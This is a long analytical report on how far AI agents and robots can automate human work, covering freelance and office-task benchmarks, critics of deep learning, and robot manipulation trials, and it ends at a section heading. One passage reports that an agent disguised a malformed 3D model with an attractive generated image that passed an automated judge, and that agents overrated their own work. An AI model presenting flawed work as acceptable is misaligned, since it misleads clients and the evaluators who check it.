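The best agent achieved 2.5 per cent in October 2025. By July 2026, the rates were 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had earlier given 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, but that figure covered only the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI have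 since released several stronger models, so these figures are probably too low for December.

Some of the improvement came from a better harness. The Center for AI Safety gave the agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. It also found that agents overrated their own work, so it added a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the files, compares them with the brief and reports any problems, and the first agent revises the work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. This improved the results, as one would expect if careful checking could catch many of the errors.

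An AI critic misses a lot, though. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators' pass rates for earlier models. But it passed 17.9 per cent of projects by the newer GPT-5.5, while people passed 6.3 per cent, and 18.8 per cent of those by Opus 4.8, while people passed 8.3 per cent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture to accompany it. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to notice this, and agents are still poor at operating that kind of software. The judge therefore tended to miss errors in the kinds of work agents were bad at, much as the models in Kelly's test failed the same visual questions.

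A client who used Fable 5 in July would also not have known which one in six projects would turn out well. The Center for AI Safety set a limit of $150 per project for the model. At that limit, 240 attempts would have cost $36,000 and produced 38 acceptable results. That is about $950 per acceptable result, more than the freelancers charged, even before paying someone to find the acceptable ones. Prices and success rates change quickly, but finished work can be expensive despite a low price per attempt when most attempts fail.

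Models succeeded about as often on the projects that took people a long time as on the short ones, so time horizons don't describe this kind of work. For example, the models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they took only minutes to make some digital art that takes a person hours.

### Ordinary office tasks

Models do far better on written work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the Remote Labor Index with two other tests in February. GDPval, from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations and includes tasks such as preparing a customer's quote from a price list. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers, with the relevant files hidden among irrelevant ones.

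| Test | Tasks | Average human time | Method of judging | Best score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Experts compare the result with a professional's | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI applies a list of criteria | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | People compare the result with a professional's | 4% |

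In GDPval, the experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work or called it a tie on 74 per cent of tasks. By roughly the same standard, the best agent scored 4 per cent in the Remote Labor Index. The difference is most likely because the index's freelance projects involve pictures, sound and specialised software, and contain more details that can go wrong.

The largest study of this kind is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) from the research group MIT FutureTech. They tested language models on more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used only tasks with a substantial written part in which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. For each task they wrote up to two concrete examples and had five of 41 models complete each one. People with experience of the work then gave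 more than 60,000 ratings, from 1 to 9, for how a manager would see the result. A score of 7 means that the manager could use the result without editing, 8 that it matches an average worker's and 9 that it is better.

Across all models, 60 per cent of the results scored at least 7, about 50 per cent scored at least 8, and 27 per cent scored 9. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' share of usable results rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues expect the share to reach 88 to 97 per cent by 2030 if the trend continues, but they regard this as a fast scenario because progress may slow.

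The success rate depended surprisingly little on task length. Making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which means a fall from 60 per cent to about 53. If a ten-hour task were simply ten one-hour tasks in a row, each with a 60 per cent chance of success and no corrections, the success rate would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. Evidently most long office tasks do not require every part to be right. One weak paragraph does not ruin a report, although one wrong line can stop a program from running.

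Mertens and colleagues infer that workers will see AI improve gradually at nearly everything, instead of suddenly mastering one group of tasks after another. That seems plausible for written work. But the raters only imagine how a manager would react to a document, and some mistakes become apparent only when someone relies on it. For example, a legal memo that cites the wrong clause may look usable. The ratings are therefore better evidence that models produce acceptable drafts than that nobody needs to check them.

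How much human labour this saves depends on what happens when the AI fails. Suppose an employee needs one hour to check an AI's work on a seven-hour task, accepts it 74 per cent of the time and otherwise does the task from scratch. She then spends an average of 1 + 0.26 × 7 ≈ 2.8 hours per task instead of seven. An employer might need fewer than half as many people for this work, although the AI couldn't replace any of them completely. For a 29-hour freelance project with a 15.8 per cent success rate and two hours of checking, the average is 2 + 0.842 × 29 ≈ 26.4 hours, so using the AI hardly seems worthwhile.

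### From tasks to whole jobs

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on these tests would not imply that AI could take over whole jobs. Each task is clearly described, and those in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index include all the necessary information and little else. The system delivers its work once and doesn't have to find out what a client really wants, ask for a missing file, respond to criticism or remember that the company promised something different last month. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score highly to change office jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time on execution and more on planning, delegating and checking.

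Their argument is about what one can infer from a test, and it doesn't establish that AI can't do the rest. A model that can prepare a quote may also be able to ask the customer a sensible question about it. But the argument does show what researchers would have to test next.

Others object to the choice of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think GDPval was wrong to pick fields by their share of the economy, because companies will use expensive models only where they are most valuable. Their 206 tasks come from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. That is a reasonable way to predict where AI will earn money. GDPval's wide range of occupations is more informative about whether machines can do all human work, but even GDPval leaves out physical work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2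 almost as good as most human experts at most computer-based intellectual tasks, but points out that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of the METR staff's own work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, although METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are a few tasks from an unusual workplace, and the same models can do a week of programming.

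Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and judged the results by the standard the institute expects of its employees. None met that standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. A research institute may be more demanding than many employers, and its work isn't typical of office jobs. But these were the strongest public models in November 2026, and the tasks were ones that somebody needed done.

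## Whether the limits belong to deep learning itself

The failures of the November 2026 models at Epoch AI's own work show what those models lacked. To show that no deep learning system could ever do such work, one would have to explain what in the method itself would prevent more data, more computing power and better training from closing the gap.

Critics of deep learning also doubt different kinds of machines. The psychologist Gary Marcus doubts neural networks that work without explicit symbols and rules. LeCun doubts language models but builds other kinds of neural networks. Most of the AI researchers who answered a 2025 survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. Even if all of them are right, machines with neural networks at their core could still take over most jobs.

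### Marcus and the training space

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus listed ten defects of the method. Networks needed huge amounts of data, coped badly when a task changed slightly, had no natural way to represent clauses within clauses, and rarely inferred anything beyond what a text stated. They were also opaque, made little use of existing knowledge, couldn't distinguish causation from correlation, relied on the world staying stable, gave answers that nobody could fully trust, and were hard to engineer with. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so he was mostly describing the systems of the time.

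Marcus expected the trouble to last because of an experiment he did in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could then copy some even numbers they had not been trained on, but when he gave them 15 (1111 in binary), they returned 14 (1110). The correct last digit had been 0 in every example, so training had pushed the last output towards 0 whatever the input. Adding units and layers didn't help. He concluded that networks can fill in gaps within a "training space" around their examples but can't go beyond it, and he saw many of the ten defects as extensions of this problem.

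The examples in that experiment fit the rules "copy the number" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" equally well. People choose the first because they already know what copying is. Marcus reported that training on odd numbers in another context didn't give his small networks the same tendency, but much larger networks seem to acquire many such tendencies from text. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. His example was "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21. Two years later, GPT-3 could use made-up words after reading their definitions. Marcus also thought deep learning had little to offer on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, which current chatbots answer easily.

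Marcus could reply that the training space has grown to include most of what people write about, and that networks still can't generalise beyond it. He was right that they need far more data than people do. But if the space is that large, this limit would protect only jobs whose surprises are unlike anything people have written down. ARC Prize designed its private games to fall outside what models had practised, and the best models now complete them.

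Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with symbols rather than abandon it. He had in mind symbols like those in the equation f = ma, which works for any values of m and a, including ones nobody has tried. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) still consider such hybrids the most promising path and reject the idea that scaling is enough. In a May post, Marcus (2026) went further, claiming that "Neurosymbolic AI is saving deep learning from hitting the wall".

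Marcus has a point, because many current agents write and run programs, which consist of explicit symbols and rules. But a trained network writes those programs and controls when they run. If such an agent counts as deep learning, developers have added much of what was missing without abandoning deep learning. If it counts as a hybrid, Marcus may be right about pure networks, but his argument no longer applies to the machines employers can buy.

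### LeCun and the physical world

In January, LeCun argued that language models can't build an adequate world model by predicting text (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). In his view, an agent needs such a model to predict what its actions will cause, and so to act sensibly. LeCun thinks language models have done well because "language is easy". As evidence that the physical world is harder, he pointed out that we have no domestic robots and no "level-five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could.

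He made the same case in Seoul in October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He accepted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but said that most information about the real world is much less predictable. He added that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which trains world models on video. Some video models try to predict every pixel of the next frame, which wastes computation on unpredictable details. If a waiter's tray tips, no model can predict where each drop of wine will land, but a useful one should predict that the glasses will slide off. LeCun's approach therefore converts the video into a more abstract description and predicts how that description will change. A robot could use such a model to compare possible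 movements and choose the one with the best predicted result.

The general claim that language models can't build world models is too strong. The small network trained on Othello moves built an internal board, and GPT-6 Astra wrote working simulators of games it had never seen. LeCun's case is stronger for physical work, because simulating a game on a grid of coloured cells is weak evidence that a model can handle a wet floor. His example of a teenager learning to drive is less persuasive than it seems, because she has watched things move for sixteen years before she first drives. The comparison suggests that machines lack this background, and LeCun's own company assumes that neural networks can learn it from video. If he is right, developers will need different data and a different training goal, but they can keep using deep learning.

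### What the AAAI survey asked

Critics often cite AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The panel surveyed the association's members and other researchers, and 475 people responded. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and a fifth in corporate research, and around 20 per cent of all respondents were students. Seventy-six per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence. Fortune (2025) presented this result as support for LeCun's view that scaling up language models won't lead to human-level AI.

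The 76 per cent is probably a share of fewer than the full 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55 per cent chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose robots and other AI with a body. If a similar share chose the questions on general intelligence, roughly 150 to 260 people answered them.

The question was also about scaling up, so someone who thinks deep learning needs one more good idea would have to answer "unlikely". Some respondents did want a larger change. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Yet the panel, in its chapter on AI with a body, found "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building agents that perform as well as people. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so the survey predates most of the progress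 that might have changed respondents' minds.

### Practice and added parts

Much of that progress came from changes in how developers train and run models. In reinforcement learning, which follows initial training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model can learn this way from solutions that no person wrote. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly came from such later training and from giving models more computing power to work through a problem. Larger initial training runs were still helping too.

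This weakens the argument that a network can only recombine what people have put in its training set. But reinforcement learning works best when results are easy to check, and nobody can write a short program to check whether a bereaved customer felt well looked after.

Scaling may also become too expensive. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) identifies larger models and more data as the main driver of the past decade's progress, but questions how long the economy, chip production and energy supplies can sustain exponential growth. Limits on money and materials could stop progress as effectively as a flaw in deep learning itself.

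Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. Kahn quotes him as saying in January that AI might need "one or two more breakthroughs" to match all human cognitive abilities. The gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continually, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. Since then, models have improved at unfamiliar games and at learning from practice. These gains came mostly from more training and better note-keeping, and did not require replacing neural networks.

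### The AI Security Institute's list

In *Understanding AI Trajectories* (2025), published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues concluded that, as of September 2025, AI systems lacked the general abilities needed to automate cognitive labour on a large scale. They also proposed eight indicators of progress, which make their list of limits more useful by giving readers a way to judge whether the limits are being overcome. AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), discusses the limits under six headings.

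| Limit | AISI's assessment in autumn 2025 | Change by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check | Behind mathematics and coding | Some progress, but still behind |
| Long tasks | People ahead on tasks of more than a few hours | Software tasks of about a working week |
| Messy environments | A model running a vending machine made no profit | Unclear |
| Reliability | Confident errors that compound over many steps | Better, with frequent mistakes about pictures |
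| Learning on the job | No natural way to keep learning after release | Large gains in one board game, through notes |
| Original insight | AI-written papers mostly recycled ideas | Work on unproved conjectures in mathematics |

The length of the tasks that models can complete is the easiest change to measure. AISI extrapolated a doubling time of seven months and expected models to complete month-long software tasks half of the time by 2030. A working month is about 167 hours, so a model that can complete 40-hour tasks would reach month-long ones after just over two more doublings, which would take seven or eight months at the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling.

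Most of the experts AISI interviewed considered the lack of original insight a major shortcoming, but by January 2026, according to Kahn, advanced AI systems had begun to tackle unproved mathematical conjectures. Hassabis still wants to see AI come up with important conjectures of its own, which he considers much harder than proving other people's.

Progress in messy environments is hard to judge. Agents have improved at freelance projects, but the tests didn't include negotiating with clients or dealing with interruptions. For learning on the job, AISI suggested watching for models that update their own weights in real applications. The recent gains came from notes rather than weight updates, so they match the indicator's purpose more closely than its wording.

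Several of the obstacles on AISI's list shrank within about a year while developers kept the same basic method. This does not show that the remaining limits are temporary. AISI mostly interviewed experts who already expected larger language models to be enough, so its list contains the obstacles that optimists saw.

### Winograd sentences

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test of understanding than conversation. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence ending in "small". Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a program that always picks the nearer noun will be right only half the time.

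Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that in 2011 it seemed reasonable to think a machine would need common sense to pass. Programs did little better than chance at the 2016 contest, so Gorbatenko took the result as a sign of an intrinsic flaw. In 2018, systems based on BERT still did no better on one version of the challenge than a program that always gave the most common answer. By November 2019, a language model further trained on similar sentences had reached 90.1 per cent on the standard set.

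In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of the test's creators that it would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus and several of the people behind the challenge, agree with him. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes two reasons to doubt the high scores. Some answers could be guessed from statistics about which words occur together, and changing the tense or gender, or substituting a synonym, easily caused models to make mistakes.

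Hofstadter expected narrow tricks, but the method that succeeded was general. The models of 2019 learned from ordinary text before anyone trained them on pronouns. Their successors use the same basic method and can write software and play unfamiliar games. Leading models now handle Winograd sentences without difficulty. The weakness behind the old doubts remains in a milder form, since models in the Google researchers' test sometimes answered a familiar version of a question instead of the one they were given.

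### A horse riding an astronaut

In 2022, Marcus pointed out that image generators asked for a horse riding an astronaut tended to draw an astronaut riding a horse. He took this as evidence that they matched words to typical scenes without understanding how the words fit together. The mistake resembled the trouble with sentence structure that he had described in 2018, since word order determines who rides whom.

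By 2025, the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw the horse on top. Success on one famous prompt is poor evidence by itself, because developers knew about the prompt and discussions and pictures of it had spread across the internet. But generators have also become much better at other unusual combinations, so the original failure didn't show a permanent inability to represent who does what to whom.

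Leading AI systems have more trouble with images. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space among the simple tasks these systems could fail. In November, errors in visual perception accounted for most of the wrong answers in the Google researchers' test.

### Altered images

Gorbatenko's other example, pictures altered too slightly for people to notice, has remained a problem for much longer. Researchers reported it in 2013. Five years later, Marcus wrote that nobody had found a robust solution, and described a 3D-printed turtle that a network mistook for a rifle.

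A simplified classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of the n numbers in a picture by a weight and adds up the results, and calls the picture a stop sign if the total is positive. An attacker who knows the weights can change every number by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the total. The total then falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and all the weights are the same size, w. If an attacker changes every number by ε in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 150,528 × ε × w. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by only about 388 × ε × w, where 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528. The attacker's changes are therefore about 388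 times as effective as random noise, though both pictures may look unchanged to a person. Deep networks are more complicated, but they often behave in roughly this way when the changes are very small.

Training networks on altered pictures makes them harder to fool, but by 2024 this had not made them as robust as people. Better scores on ordinary photographs don't show that a network is robust, because an attacker searches for the rare pictures that cause mistakes. Here Gorbatenko may have identified a lasting weakness of the usual training methods. This weakness matters a great deal for a security camera that criminals want to deceive, but much less for a robot waiter, whose customers have little reason to deceive it.

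### What past failures can predict

The pronoun and horse examples each seemed to be a barrier, but about three years later models handled them routinely, without a change of basic method. So a failure in today's models is weak evidence that their successors will fail too. But we can't use these cases to estimate the rate at which limits are overcome. People remember them because critics made them famous, and fame encourages developers to work on a problem. The altered images were also famous, and more than a decade of work didn't remove that weakness.

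A machine can also pass a test well before it has the ability the test was meant to measure. In 2019, machines could pass a test of understanding pronouns, but they still could not do the work an employer might have expected from that result.

Some methods do have limits that further work can't remove. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares Marcus's list with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's much earlier criticism of AI, made when most researchers wrote symbols and rules by hand. Machines now handle everyday conversation, which those programs never did well, but only because researchers switched to learning from data. Dreyfus's successors could likewise be right that deep learning has such limits. That would delay the automation of the remaining work until somebody found another method, but it wouldn't rule it out. Marcus himself wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still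 faced with the same fundamental challenges* that general intelligence isn't impossible but will need a "paradigm shift".

The limits that developers overcame quickly were also ones they could work on with text and pictures already on the internet, or with programs that check answers automatically. There is no comparable collection of recordings of what hands feel and do as they carry plates or wash glasses, and a robot that practises on real glasses breaks some of them.

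## What robots can and cannot do with their hands

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Researchers call this *Moravec's paradox*. The usual explanation is that animals evolved seeing, balancing and grasping over many millions of years, and our brains do these things without our noticing, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes conscious effort. People therefore underestimate how hard it is to pick up a wine glass, and they can't explain how they do it in enough detail for a programmer to copy them.

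A network that learns from examples doesn't need an explanation of the task, but physical work is still hard to learn, partly because there are few recordings of what hands do and feel. Many objects also change shape. Six numbers are enough to describe where a plate is and how it is tilted, but no short list of numbers describes a crumpled napkin. A robot also has to act while things are moving, whereas a chess program can calculate for a minute while the board stays the same. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models tested could produce one every few seconds.

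### From camera images to movements

A common kind of robot foundation model is the *vision-language-action model*. If someone tells the robot to put a glass in the rack, the model works roughly like this:

1. Software cuts the camera images into small patches and the instruction into tokens, turns them all into lists of numbers, and adds the robot's current joint positions.
2. A network that has usually learned from pictures and text on the web combines these lists, which connects the patches that show the glass with the word "glass".
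3. Another part of the network turns the result into a short series of movements, such as a target angle for each joint and how far to close the gripper.
4. Ordinary control software drives the motors towards those targets.
5. The cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats, so the robot can adjust its grip if the glass slips.

Some models output movements as tokens, much as a language model outputs words. Figure's *Helix* says the company's model of the same name, which controls its humanoid robots, outputs continuous values instead because tokens become unwieldy when a robot has many joints. According to Alex Knowledge Base's *Helix*, a small network of 80 million weights produces the movements, running 200 times a second.

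Developers train these models mostly on demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times. Training makes the model's movements more like the person's, for example by minimising the average squared difference between them. But if half of the demonstrators reach round a bottle on the left and half on the right, the movement that minimises this average goes straight into the bottle. Some developers therefore train models to produce one plausible movement from the range of demonstrations, rather than the average.

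Developers fine-tune a foundation model for a particular job by training it further on demonstrations of that job. The broad training beforehand is supposed to reduce the number of demonstrations needed and help the robot cope with unfamiliar things. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tested this by leaving out parts of the training data for its model π0.5. In situations unlike its training, the full model followed instructions 94 per cent of the time. Without pictures and text from the web, it followed them 80 per cent of the time, and without recordings from stationary robots in many other places, only 33 per cent. In familiar situations, leaving out the web data made no difference.

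### Fourteen tasks

Videos of robots are a poor guide to what they can do, because companies choose which attempts to show and often speed them up. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, looked for evidence about 14 specific tasks. They considered robots of any shape, provided that no person was controlling them, and placed each task at one of five stages as of February 2026:

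- *Early research*: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- *Significant limits in the lab*: robots have shown some of the skills, under severe constraints.
- *Validated in the lab*: robots can do most of what the task requires fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- *Pilot deployment*: robots do the work in the real world, but in few places or with a limited scope.
- *Production deployment*: robots do the work commercially and meet the industry's standards for safety and quality.

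| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Production | Reliability above 99% |
| Inspecting things underwater | Production | Years of commercial use |
| Taking a person through a large building | Pilot | Autonomous wheelchairs at Narita Airport |
| Delivering food at least 500 metres | Pilot | Wheeled robots and drones in a few cities |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in the lab | About 95% accuracy in an uncut one-hour video |
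| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | All parts of the task, including in unfamiliar homes |
| Inserting small objects precisely | Significant limits | Success with particular keys and earphones |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Success only with sockets that are easy to reach |
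| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Separate parts of the job, never all of it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Water on the leaves and floor |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits | No robot closed the bag |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot held planks while a person did the screwing |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Single dishes, with some ingredients cut by people |

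Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, picks and stows goods as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. The figure of over 99 per cent for such warehouses comes from interviews with roboticists, who thought it might be as high as 99.9 per cent. Warehouse picking also suits robots because errors don't compound. If Vulcan can't handle an item, it calls for a person, and the next item is unaffected.

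The furniture robot at the University of California, Berkeley, could handle only one type of plank, and the researchers had fitted the last plank with special handles. Tasks that need precision take a lot of training even when they look simple. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and the robot succeeded 70 per cent of the time. On a messier version, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time after 3,000 demonstrations.

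A robot's success at a task can depend more on the conditions than on the skill required. The battery maker CATL reports that its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99 per cent reliability, in a factory where the packs and connectors don't change much. No robot has yet connected the cables inside a PC, where space is cramped and a robot's own hand can block its view.

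Laundry shows a similar difference between uniform and varied work. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99 per cent passed quality checks. In a 24-hour test, a DYNA robot folded over 850 napkins without help, or about one every 100 seconds. Rivière and Denain put its speed at about 60 per cent of a person's, which seems too high because a person can fold a napkin in much less than a minute. A household's laundry also includes jeans, inside-out T-shirts and button-up shirts. Physical Intelligence's robot took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt, and somebody had to button the shirts before it could fold them.

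The ratings depend partly on how Rivière and Denain define each task. To count as able to cook, a robot must learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which is harder than repeating one dish. Moving around is easier for robots than handling objects because small errors rarely matter. A robot can cross a room while ten centimetres off course, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. That is why robots still struggle to empty a kitchen bin, even though a helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, where radio signals arrive too late for anyone to steer it.

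### Transfer and speed

Rivière and Denain regard poor transfer as the main obstacle to using robots more widely. *Transfer* means doing a learned task with objects or in places not included in the training. Physical Intelligence's robot, for example, could unlock a box and a door, but the demonstrations included no other locks. It turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned those two specific locks. A simpler machine built for one lock would do that job better.

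A factory can manage without much transfer because engineers can keep the parts and their positions the same, but homes and restaurants change constantly. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of training data for most tasks of this kind. That is impressively little, but a restaurant owner wouldn't want to spend even one hour steering a robot each time she bought new plates.

Speed is less of a problem. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but they can work longer hours. A robot that works 20 hours a day, seven days a week, puts in 140 hours to an employee's 40, so it can take 3.5 times as long over each task and still do as much. If it takes ten times as long, the employer needs about three robots to replace one person, and whether that is practical depends on what they cost and how many manufacturers can build. Slowness matters more when somebody is waiting,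 so it is a bigger problem when serving food in a restaurant than when doing a family's laundry.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The best new evidence on transfer came in September, when Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested its robots there without any new training. The robots used a model called Helix 2.5 to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56 per cent) in a blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

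腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and that a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. If tidying succeeded at the overall rate of 56 per cent and errors with different toys were independent, the robot would have dealt with each toy correctly about 96 per cent of the time, since 0.96¹⁴ is about 0.56. A family that doesn't mind picking up the odd toy might therefore find such a robot more useful than they would expect from the 56 per cent figure.

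Figure calls these results "zero-shot", meaning that the homes and objects were new to the robots. The term usually means that a system had no examples of the task, but Figure had trained the robots on all three tasks in other places. It then checked that the toys, towels and bedding in the trials had not appeared in that training. The results are good evidence that the robots can transfer these skills to new homes and objects, but they don't show that a robot can do any chore an owner asks for.

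The robots also showed some ability to recover from errors. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which a robot failed to grasp the last item, changed its angle and tried again. The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. Figure's robots can be quicker when they work together. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes two of them tidying a bedroom in under two minutes.

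On Rivière and Denain's scale, laundry and tidying still belong at "validated in the lab". Figure ran its trials in real homes, but nobody was relying on the robots to do the housework. The 56 per cent success rate is also well below the 90 per cent or more that Rivière and Denain think would open up a large consumer market. The trials didn't include cooking, washing-up or furniture assembly, so the ratings for those tasks don't change either.

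Figure's results make the widely reported 88% failure rate for robots on household tasks look dated. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) took that number from Stanford University's AI Index in April. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because Figure picked three tasks and trained its robots to do them.

It would also help if developers could reuse what one robot has learned in a different robot. In October, Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduced Dream-1, a model that can control two-armed robots with simple grippers without any demonstrations from those robots. A buyer would not have to collect data before a new robot could do anything, but this does not establish how reliably the robot would work.

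It is hard to say which approach is ahead. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* compares three public rankings and finds that no model leads all of them. The tests mostly involve picking things up and putting them somewhere else. The older model π0.5 still ranks well, probably because it was trained on tens of thousands of hours of good robot recordings that newer competitors don't have.

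### The data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates how far robots lag behind vision-language models in training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings and took a little under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

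Goldberg doesn't expect it to take that long. He agrees that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that simulation and online video are shortcuts. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but badly for hands, because a tiny error in modelling friction or how a surface gives can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional footage.

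He therefore recommends putting robots to work now, using conventional engineering for whatever learned models can't yet do reliably, and collecting data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of recordings in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when that happens. The plan's advantage is that customers pay for the data. But package sorters mostly produce data about packages, and the plan relies on robots moving step by step from one skill to similar ones.

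Other companies are betting on the shortcuts. SkildAI trains models in simulation on many kinds of robot body, 1X derives movements from a model that generates video, and Figure records people. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reported that robots could find their way through cluttered rooms after training only on video from people's own viewpoint. The company has since built a much larger collection, called Index. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to it each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second.

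That amounts to 2,100 years of recordings per year. At a constant rate, Index would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 48 years, or in less than six if the rate doubled every year. However, Goldberg was counting data that combines video with a robot's motor commands, which recordings of people don't include. The comparison is useful only if recordings of people can stand in for recordings of robots.

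Figure's trials suggest that human recordings can teach robots, at least in part. The company compared two models with the same design and the same demonstrations of the three tasks, but trained only one of them on Index first. The model without Index succeeded in 9 per cent of trials, and the one with it in 56 per cent. Performance also improved steadily as Figure added more of the recordings. This is strong evidence that human recordings are more than marginally useful to robots. It is weaker evidence for precise work, because a hand can be a centimetre or two out and still pick up a towel.

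### Touch

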